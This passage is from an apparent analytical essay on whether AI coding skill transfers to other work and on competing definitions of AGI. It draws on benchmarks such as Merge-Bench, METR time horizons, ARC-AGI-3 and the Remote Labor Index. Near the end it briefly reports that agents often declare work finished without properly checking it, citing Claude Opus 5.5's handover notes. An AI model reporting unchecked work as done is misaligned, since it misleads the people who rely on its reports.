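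The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline significant and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Burnham also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have affected the components. He gives more weight to the money that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries. If training on code improved everything else, they would have less reason to buy that data, though they might still buy it if transfer were strong but incomplete.

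He suggests finding a test that developers are unlikely to have prepared for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to doing this. It adapted three human psychological tests, which cover abstract patterns, working memory and noticing that a rule has changed. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks, which favours a broad common ability. But scores on the picture-based, multiple-choice version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the ordinary benchmarks. With so few models, neither figure is precise, but the second suggests that the ordinary benchmarks leave some abilities out.

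### A small model trained on merge conflicts

Resolving merge conflicts well does not require a model as capable as the best general ones, so a high score on them is not by itself good evidence of general capability. Schesch and Ernst, who built Merge-Bench, showed this with LLMergeJ, a model they trained. It has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the leading commercial models are thought to be far larger.

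They started with R1 14B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and collected 3,424 conflicts from 67 popular Java projects, none of which appears in the test. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each of the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training took four days on one graphics processor.

The reward for resolving a conflict was:

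- 1.0 for exactly the developer's text;
- 0.5 for the same code with different comments or spacing;
- 0.1 for leaving the conflict unresolved;
- 0 for anything else.

The model could also earn one point for reasoning before it answered and one for using the right format. It produced 16 answers for each conflict. Training then made answers with rewards above the average of those 16 more likely, and answers with rewards below it less likely.

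The table shows the results on Merge-Bench's Java conflicts. The last column, calculated from the first two, covers only the conflicts that the model tried to resolve. Qwen3-14B is a model of the same size that Schesch and Ernst trained on the same conflicts to imitate the developers' answers.

| Model | Same code as the developer | Different code | Left unresolved | Matches among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
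| R1 14B | 13.4% | 15.4% | 70.7% | 47% |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.6% | 8.7% | 74.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B after imitation | 44.7% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 55% |

LLMergeJ came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.5%), ahead of o3 Pro (54.3%) and Claude Opus 4 (51.2%). It scored more than four times as high as R1 14B.

Much of this improvement came from attempting more conflicts. R1 14B attempted 29% of them and LLMergeJ attempted 94%. If R1 14B had attempted as many and still matched the developer 47% of the time, it would have scored about 44%. By this estimate, about 30 of the 45 points gained came from attempting more conflicts and 15 from resolving them better. The 15 points are probably an underestimate, because the conflicts that R1 14B did not attempt were probably harder than average.

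The reward explains why LLMergeJ came to attempt resolutions so readily. A model gets 0.1 for leaving a conflict unresolved, so attempting a resolution earns more reward on average whenever the chance of an exact match is above 10%. A developer would want much better odds, such as a two-in-three chance if a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Raising the reward for leaving a conflict unresolved to about 0.67 would train the model to that threshold. Schesch and Ernst note that changing this reward would be an easy way to make the model more cautious.

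The comparison with the commercial models was also somewhat uneven. Schesch and Ernst trained LLMergeJ with the same prompt and almost the same scoring rule that they later used to test it, so it could learn what kind of answer would score well. The commercial models received the prompt without any examples, so some of LLMergeJ's advantage may come from familiarity with the test.

After four days of training, LLMergeJ, a small model, scored higher than o3 Pro on Java merge conflicts, though nobody would expect it to match o3 Pro across a wide range of subjects. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of general capability. But LLMergeJ didn't learn everything from the 3,424 conflicts it trained on. Its base model, R1 14B, could already read Java and reason about a problem, and the same training would have done little for a model that could do neither.

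LLMergeJ also doesn't show how the large models learned to merge. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have earned the same score whether its developers trained it on merge conflicts or it picked up the skill from other code or from learning to reason about other subjects.

### What a transfer experiment needs

To measure transfer, researchers can train a model on code and test it on another kind of task before and after. They also need to give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on something else. Otherwise, they might mistake a general benefit of further training, such as learning to finish an answer within the length limit, for transfer from code.

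Schesch and Ernst tested their model LLMergeJ before and after training, but only on Java conflicts. They trained it on one language because they had limited resources. They don't know whether the method would work as well for other languages, but they hope so because the commercial models behaved similarly across all 11 languages in Merge-Bench. That similarity is a correlation between scores, so it can't show whether learning to merge Java would help LLMergeJ resolve a conflict in C.

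A useful experiment could test LLMergeJ on tasks at increasing distances from its training:

1. Conflicts in C or Python.
2. Semantic conflicts, such as the missing function in the shop's `invoice.py`.
3. Ordinary bug fixes.
4. Two lawyers' edits to a contract.

Training would have taught the model about Java if its advantage over R1 14B disappeared at the first step, and something about reconciling people's intentions if the advantage lasted until the fourth. The comparison should also account for how often each model attempts an answer, because a model that attempts more will score higher on any test that doesn't penalise mistakes, even if its answers are no better.

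The same method would work for larger models. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3 and gained about six points on its coding benchmark. Testing both models on tasks unrelated to code would show whether the training also improved other skills or made them worse.

Training a model on code could make it worse at other kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues found that further training after a model's initial training can have opposite effects on different benchmarks, even when they accounted for model size. Their data come from models that other people had trained in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of training on code. But the results are evidence against the idea that any training that improves one score will improve the rest.

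### How fast other skills have improved

If transfer from coding were strong, other skills should improve along with it. In July 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks in several fields by estimating a 50% time horizon for each. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives these results:

| Field | Time horizon at the time | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
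| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

Computer use was roughly two years behind software. Its time horizon was 50 times shorter, so it needed between five and six doublings to reach the level software had then, which would take almost two years at four months each. The two horizons grew at similar rates, which could mean that the same improvements helped both fields or that companies worked on both.

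The gap shows that a model good at software wasn't automatically good at using a mouse. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, found that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failed examples. Good judgment about code doesn't prevent these errors. Self-driving is weaker evidence about transfer, because Tesla's software isn't a coding model adapted for driving.

METR considers each of these estimates noisy. For several benchmarks, it had only an overall score, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It also notes that management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid jobs in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. The estimates are now well over a year old, and software horizons have since become much longer. METR's main results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still says that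 horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

More recent results from ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a weak area can improve. In this test, an agent enters a series of game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory.

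The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models because every model can use the standard harness, the software around the model. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, so a low score in an unfamiliar field may partly reflect a poor harness.

Astra is also a leading coding model, and exploring an unknown environment is similar to debugging in that the agent tries something, looks at the result and revises its theory. It is reasonable to suspect that some coding skill carried over. Six months is also long enough for companies to train models on similar games, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

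### Paid work outside programming

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, which The Decoder reports were worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale Labs, three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the agent succeeds if a majority consider its work at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

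The best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects, when the benchmark launched. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from less than eight months later:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leader | 4.17% | 10 |

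The project counts are calculated from the percentages, though The Decoder's figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety also gave the three newer models a better harness, which may account for part of the increase.

Mercor reported a score of 95.9% for Fable 5 on the original SWE-bench. The gap between that score and its 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show that its coding skill fails to transfer. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single general ability would produce such a gap if one benchmark were much harder than the other. The Remote Labor Index also requires a finished product that a client would accept, and METR's study of project maintainers found that coding scores fall a lot under a similar standard.

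The leading models did much better on another test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Only four tasks separate first place from fourth, and the models ran in different harnesses, so the order means little. Testers can verify the outcome of every task. This makes the tasks more like coding than much professional work is, and it makes it easier for companies to train models on similar tasks.

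In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of non-coding work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job. SWE-bench simplifies a programmer's job in much the same way. An agent could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still struggle to work out what a client wants, whether the client needs an invoice system or a contract.

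Some freelance projects involve a lot of programming even when the client is paying for something else, such as a chart or a game. If most of Fable 5's 38 successes were of this kind, its progress would mainly show that coding is useful in many jobs. Successes on projects where code helps little would be better evidence of wider ability, although the model's developers might have trained it for those projects too.

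## Does such competence count as progress toward general intelligence?

Suppose an agent could rebase branches like the shop's correctly almost every time. Researchers have proposed several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and this ability would count as much more progress under some than under others.

### What the definitions ask for

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express this as a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

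intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Here, V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A Git repository takes many bits to describe, so success in one would add almost nothing to the sum. The skills used in a rebase would matter only if they also helped in many other environments. The formula also measures average success rather than dependability.

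Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asks instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC tests, still takes this approach. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, a perfect rebase in Git proves little, because models have seen so much Git in training. It would be better evidence if an agent learned an unfamiliar version-control system from a short manual as quickly as a developer, even if it made more mistakes.

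*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do, which Krakauer calls depth and breadth. It measures performance against skilled adults. A "Competent" system does at least as well as 50% of them, an "Expert" one as well as 90%, and a "Virtuoso" one as well as 99%. An agent that rebases dependably could move up these levels, but only as a narrow system. To count as general at a given level, it would have to perform that well across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

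*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities and worth up to ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A rebase would earn no points directly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that this approach leaves out autonomous agency. An agent could therefore become much better at finishing rebases alone, perhaps because of a better harness, without its score changing.

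Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Companies pay people to rebase branches, so the skill counts directly under this definition, but it is a tiny part of economically valuable work. Reliability matters more under this definition than under the others, because an agent isn't highly autonomous if someone has to check every conflict it resolves.

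### Is work in a codebase already general?

*AGI is Here*, a post from late February 2026, argues that current models are already AGI, or what Gordon, who wrote it, calls "minimum viable AGI". He writes code with them every day and says he can delegate more to them than he would expect to give a junior engineer. In 2018, he would have expected AGI to reason in new ways, make new plans, achieve goals (including ones it set for itself along the way), and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. He thinks Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 clearly meet all but the last criterion. They can't make a peanut butter sandwich, for example, but he blames that mostly on their harnesses.

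A difficult rebase fits his criteria well. The agent has to understand a conflict that may never have occurred before, plan a repair, and set itself smaller goals, such as finding where the checkout page gets its tax rate. Nobody could write a fixed script that did this in thousands of projects.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks models became general even earlier. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports his argument that predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that can do it can take on an open-ended set of tasks. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, getting better at rebasing raises a model's level of intelligence but doesn't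 make it more general.

Both arguments set a low standard. Gordon's last criterion requires only a meaningful attempt, and an agent that rebased the shop's branch but left the tax off its invoices would have met it. One reader replied that the models' competence drops sharply outside coding, which their developers most designed them for. Another had found that the earlier Opus 4 planned well when coding but became confused in slightly unfamiliar situations. That reader would bet against Opus 4.6 being good enough outside code and maths. Gordon acknowledged in the discussion that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

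Models have improved since then. In November, an entrepreneurship professor tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several kinds of work and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The professor would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted the plan. Fable 5.2 also wrote a research paper on the fees for registering a company, which the professor judged better than what second-year PhD students usually produce, but not publishable. The paper was 182 pages long, and the model had written some of the analysis plans after seeing earlier results.

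The professor calls this "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because the model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks. These trials are better evidence of generality than another coding score would be, since they required judgment about business and research. But one person chose and judged them, and much of the work was still building websites or analysing data. The professor also stopped the business before it had any customers.

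In another trial, Fable 5.2 built a website based on a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and later ones explained poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but noticed none itself. An agent that rebases the shop's branch has to notice problems unprompted, because nobody will point out the missing tax until an invoice is wrong.

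### Is coding a special case?

Developers can train models on code more easily than on most other work. During reinforcement learning, a project's own tests can score the model's attempts, and public repositories contain an enormous number of problems, solutions and tests. Nothing similar exists for negotiating a contract, where the outcome may not be known for weeks and two good lawyers may disagree about whether it was a success. If an agent's skill comes mostly from training with automatic checks, it may be excellent at coding and much weaker at work that its training didn't cover.

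Handling a difficult rebase may be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a model than in a person. A developer who can do it has probably learned from a few hundred examples at most, so we can reasonably infer that the developer learns quickly and could learn other things too. A model may have been trained on millions of commits, so its performance could depend more on stored knowledge and less on an ability to work out something new.

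"Programming" is also a broad category. It includes adjusting a web form and inventing an algorithm, and a model could do the first thousands of times without showing any sign that it can do the second. The same applies to rebasing, which ranges from replaying commits without conflict to rewriting a feature for a new architecture.

On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of claims about AI, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He predicted that the model would do best on coding-like tasks and in other "verifiable domains", where someone can check the answer, and would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

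The opposing view is that training on checkable tasks also teaches habits that would help with a contract, such as dividing a job into parts, testing intermediate results and trying another approach when one fails. Benchmark scores can't establish whether it does. As the evidence on transfer showed, scores can rise together even if one skill doesn't improve another.

Companies can also create checkable tasks in more fields, so models may get better at contracts without getting better at learning unfamiliar work. Whether a very large collection of separately trained skills would be general intelligence depends on the definition. Most of those skills would count toward Morris and colleagues' levels, but the training would lower the score on Chollet's measure.

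Tests can't settle some of the decisions in a rebase, such as which tax rate the shop should charge or when to ask a colleague. Making those decisions well would be harder to attribute to training with automatic checks, so it would be better evidence of wider ability than passing a test suite.

### Does the effect matter more than the generality?

An AI system could change the world without being general, so one reader of *AGI is Here* prefers the term "transformative AI". The reader suggests thresholds based on what a system could do to the world. They include replacing a junior remote office worker and being good enough for an AI company to employ as a junior researcher, neither of which requires competence at everything people do.

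The research threshold matters most for coding agents. AI researchers spend much of their time writing experiments, repairing the code that runs them and combining changes from colleagues. If agents did this work, researchers could try more ideas, including ways to correct the models' weaknesses in other fields. A narrow system could thus help people build a general one sooner. On this argument, reliable rebasing matters even if it doesn't predict skill with contracts.

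The size of the effect depends on how much of the research agents can speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives an estimate. If software takes up a share f of the research time and agents make it s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The shares below are only examples:

| Share of research time spent on software | Overall speed-up if agents do it ten times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time |
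|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If writing software takes half of researchers' time, instant coding can at most double the pace of research. People still have to choose the experiments, wait for computers to run them and judge the results. METR's staff considered none of the models' test designs useful, which suggests that judgment would soon become the bottleneck. But this limit holds only if researchers keep working the same way. If experiments took very little effort to write, researchers might try every obvious idea instead of spending weeks choosing the best one.

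Unreliable rebases could also slow research down. If an agent silently dropped a change while combining two experiments, the code might still run, and the researchers could draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

The reader who proposed the thresholds thought models were not close to any of them in February. One reason was that the longest tasks they could usually finish took people about 12 hours, a limit that has since risen. The other was that models don't keep learning from experience after training, which is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Another reader saw a weak form of this learning in agents that update their own notes.

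The NDTV opinion column *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* paraphrases Chollet's objection that defining AGI as automating routine tasks describes an assembly line, not intelligence. The objection to the word "intelligence" is fair, but assembly lines transformed manufacturing without being intelligent. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, but works faster and lets him get more done. Research could speed up in the same way.

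### What failures show

A system that can write a working program but fails at a chore most people find easy may lack some general ability. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, describes Chollet's view at the time that language models couldn't reason generally and only appeared to because they had seen so many similar problems. He thought even much larger models would never do the work of AI researchers.

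The post's best evidence came from puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Models did badly on them, and even the largest models solved almost none once researchers disguised them with different words. A system that had understood the puzzles shouldn't have depended so much on the wording. But some of the disguises were unfair. One version had objects that could "feast" other objects, and the most heavily disguised puzzles would have been nearly incomprehensible to people too. The post's author changed position after OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles.

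Models have also caught up on the visual puzzles that Chollet designed. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original set. On the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, that comparison comes from the harness with OpenAI's memory features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and predictable. Its objection is now mainly that success in such games may not carry over to the real world.

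Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people while having read far less. His objection would still apply even if a model trained on much of the internet rebased a branch flawlessly.

Marcus has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks, the technology behind language models, aren't enough on their own. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. He called Astra "impressive" and felt vindicated because Astra had written down the rules of unfamiliar games in symbols before planning its moves. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is.

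His view of coding agents is similar. In a November interview discussed in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that companies now surround their models with conventional programming but don't want to admit it. Claude Code is an example. Its harness, which Anthropic published by mistake in March, has more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around the basic agent loop. By this reasoning, a dependable rebase would be a success for the model and harness together, not evidence that larger models are enough.

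Marcus is right that the harness deserves some of the credit, but that doesn't make the combination of model and harness narrow. Developers also rely on Git to find the common ancestor and on compilers to find calls to missing functions. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. The model still has to work out the purpose of each branch.

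A single failure can also have a trivial cause, such as the JSON format that lowered GLM-4.7 Flash's score on GitBench. A failure would show that something general is missing only if it persisted when testers changed the format, the instructions and the harness, and if similar failures occurred in other kinds of work.

Agents often report work as finished without checking it properly, and this failure comes close to meeting this standard. The columnist saw it in business systems, Luu saw it when Codex searched for a bug, and Claude Opus 5.5's handover notes in SWE-CoWork had the same fault. Better training may well fix it, but the pattern is stronger evidence of a general weakness than one badly resolved conflict is.

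### Moving the goalposts

Each side of this debate accuses the other of changing the definition of intelligence to suit its own position. The older accusation is against sceptics. Musser writes that after machines won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes a recurring pattern, including in much of Marcus's writing, in which someone claims that language models can never do a task and then the next version does it. As recently as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

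More recently, critics have accused companies of loosening the definition of AGI until their latest product meets it. NDTV reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced AGI twice in 2026. In March, he answered a question about an AI that could run a billion-dollar company by saying "I think we have achieved AGI". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that he declared its arrival again in September, after OpenAI launched Astra. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra, so Huang had a commercial reason to praise it. Marcus objected that Huang gave no definition and too little evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was slightly more careful, suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI.

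A test for intelligence can change while the definition stays the same. ARC Prize has introduced harder tests as models improved, but it still defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet did in 2019. Replacing a test is reasonable if a system can pass it without the ability in question. But if critics replace the test after every success, nobody can tell what result would persuade them.

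The best protection is to choose the tasks beforehand. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. A few days later, according to Diario TI, he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two. People can dispute whether the ten tasks measure AGI well, but they can check the outcome against a list that Marcus can't change.

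Marcus also co-authored a definition of AGI with Hendrycks, according to the reference list of *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). He therefore can't easily dismiss a high score on that definition's scale by switching to a different definition.

### How much one test can show

People who disagree about generality can still work out how much a particular result should change their minds. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose an agent is either "general" or "narrow", and someone thinks there is a 30% chance that it is general. The agent then attempts an ordinary rebase in Git. A general agent would pass 95% of the time, and a narrow one with plenty of training on Git would pass 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is general after a pass is:

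(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.32

Passing raises the probability that the agent is general from 30% to 32%. Now suppose the agent has to do the same job in an unfamiliar version-control system, where a general agent would pass 90% of the time and a narrow one 30%.

| Test | Pass rate if general | Pass rate if narrow | Chance of "general" after a pass | Chance of "general" after a failure |
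|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Git rebase | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Unfamiliar system | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |

A pass in Git is weak evidence because both kinds of agent would probably pass. A failure is much stronger evidence, since it is three times as likely if the agent is narrow, but it would happen only 12% of the time. The unfamiliar system is a better test because the two kinds of agent would usually get different results. Difficulty alone doesn't make a test useful, since a rebase too hard for either kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

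Repeating the Git test is necessary for measuring dependability, but it is a poor way to measure generality. If the ten results were independent, ten passes would raise the probability to about 57%, as much as one pass on the unfamiliar system. But a narrow agent with good training on Git would probably pass most of the ten for the same reason it passed the first. If every agent either always passed or always failed, the probability would stay at 32% however many rebases it completed.

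The result also depends on assumptions that people dispute. Someone who thinks coding skill comes mostly from narrow training that covers nearly every software tool might expect a narrow agent to pass the unfamiliar test 60% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability only to 39%. Someone who expected a narrow agent to pass 10% of the time would raise it to 79%. If both write down their numbers before the test, neither can decide afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

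The unfamiliar system would need careful design. If it were Git with new command names, a narrow agent could translate the names and apply its Git training. If it were as confusing as the disguised block puzzles, a general agent might fail too. With pass rates of 40% for a general agent and 10% for a narrow one, a failure would lower the probability only to 22% instead of 6%. Testers could avoid this by giving developers the same manual and practice time, and keeping only tasks that most of them could complete.

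Calling an agent either "general" or "narrow" is a simplification. An agent can be general by Morris and colleagues' standard and still learn too slowly to meet Chollet's. It can also be general to a degree. One reply to *AGI is Here* borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say exactly when they entered it but at some point need to rope themselves together.

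A more realistic calculation would give each kind of task its own probability of success. A pass on the unfamiliar system would then raise the estimate greatly for learning other new software tools, less for combining two lawyers' edits to a contract, and perhaps hardly at all for negotiating with a client.
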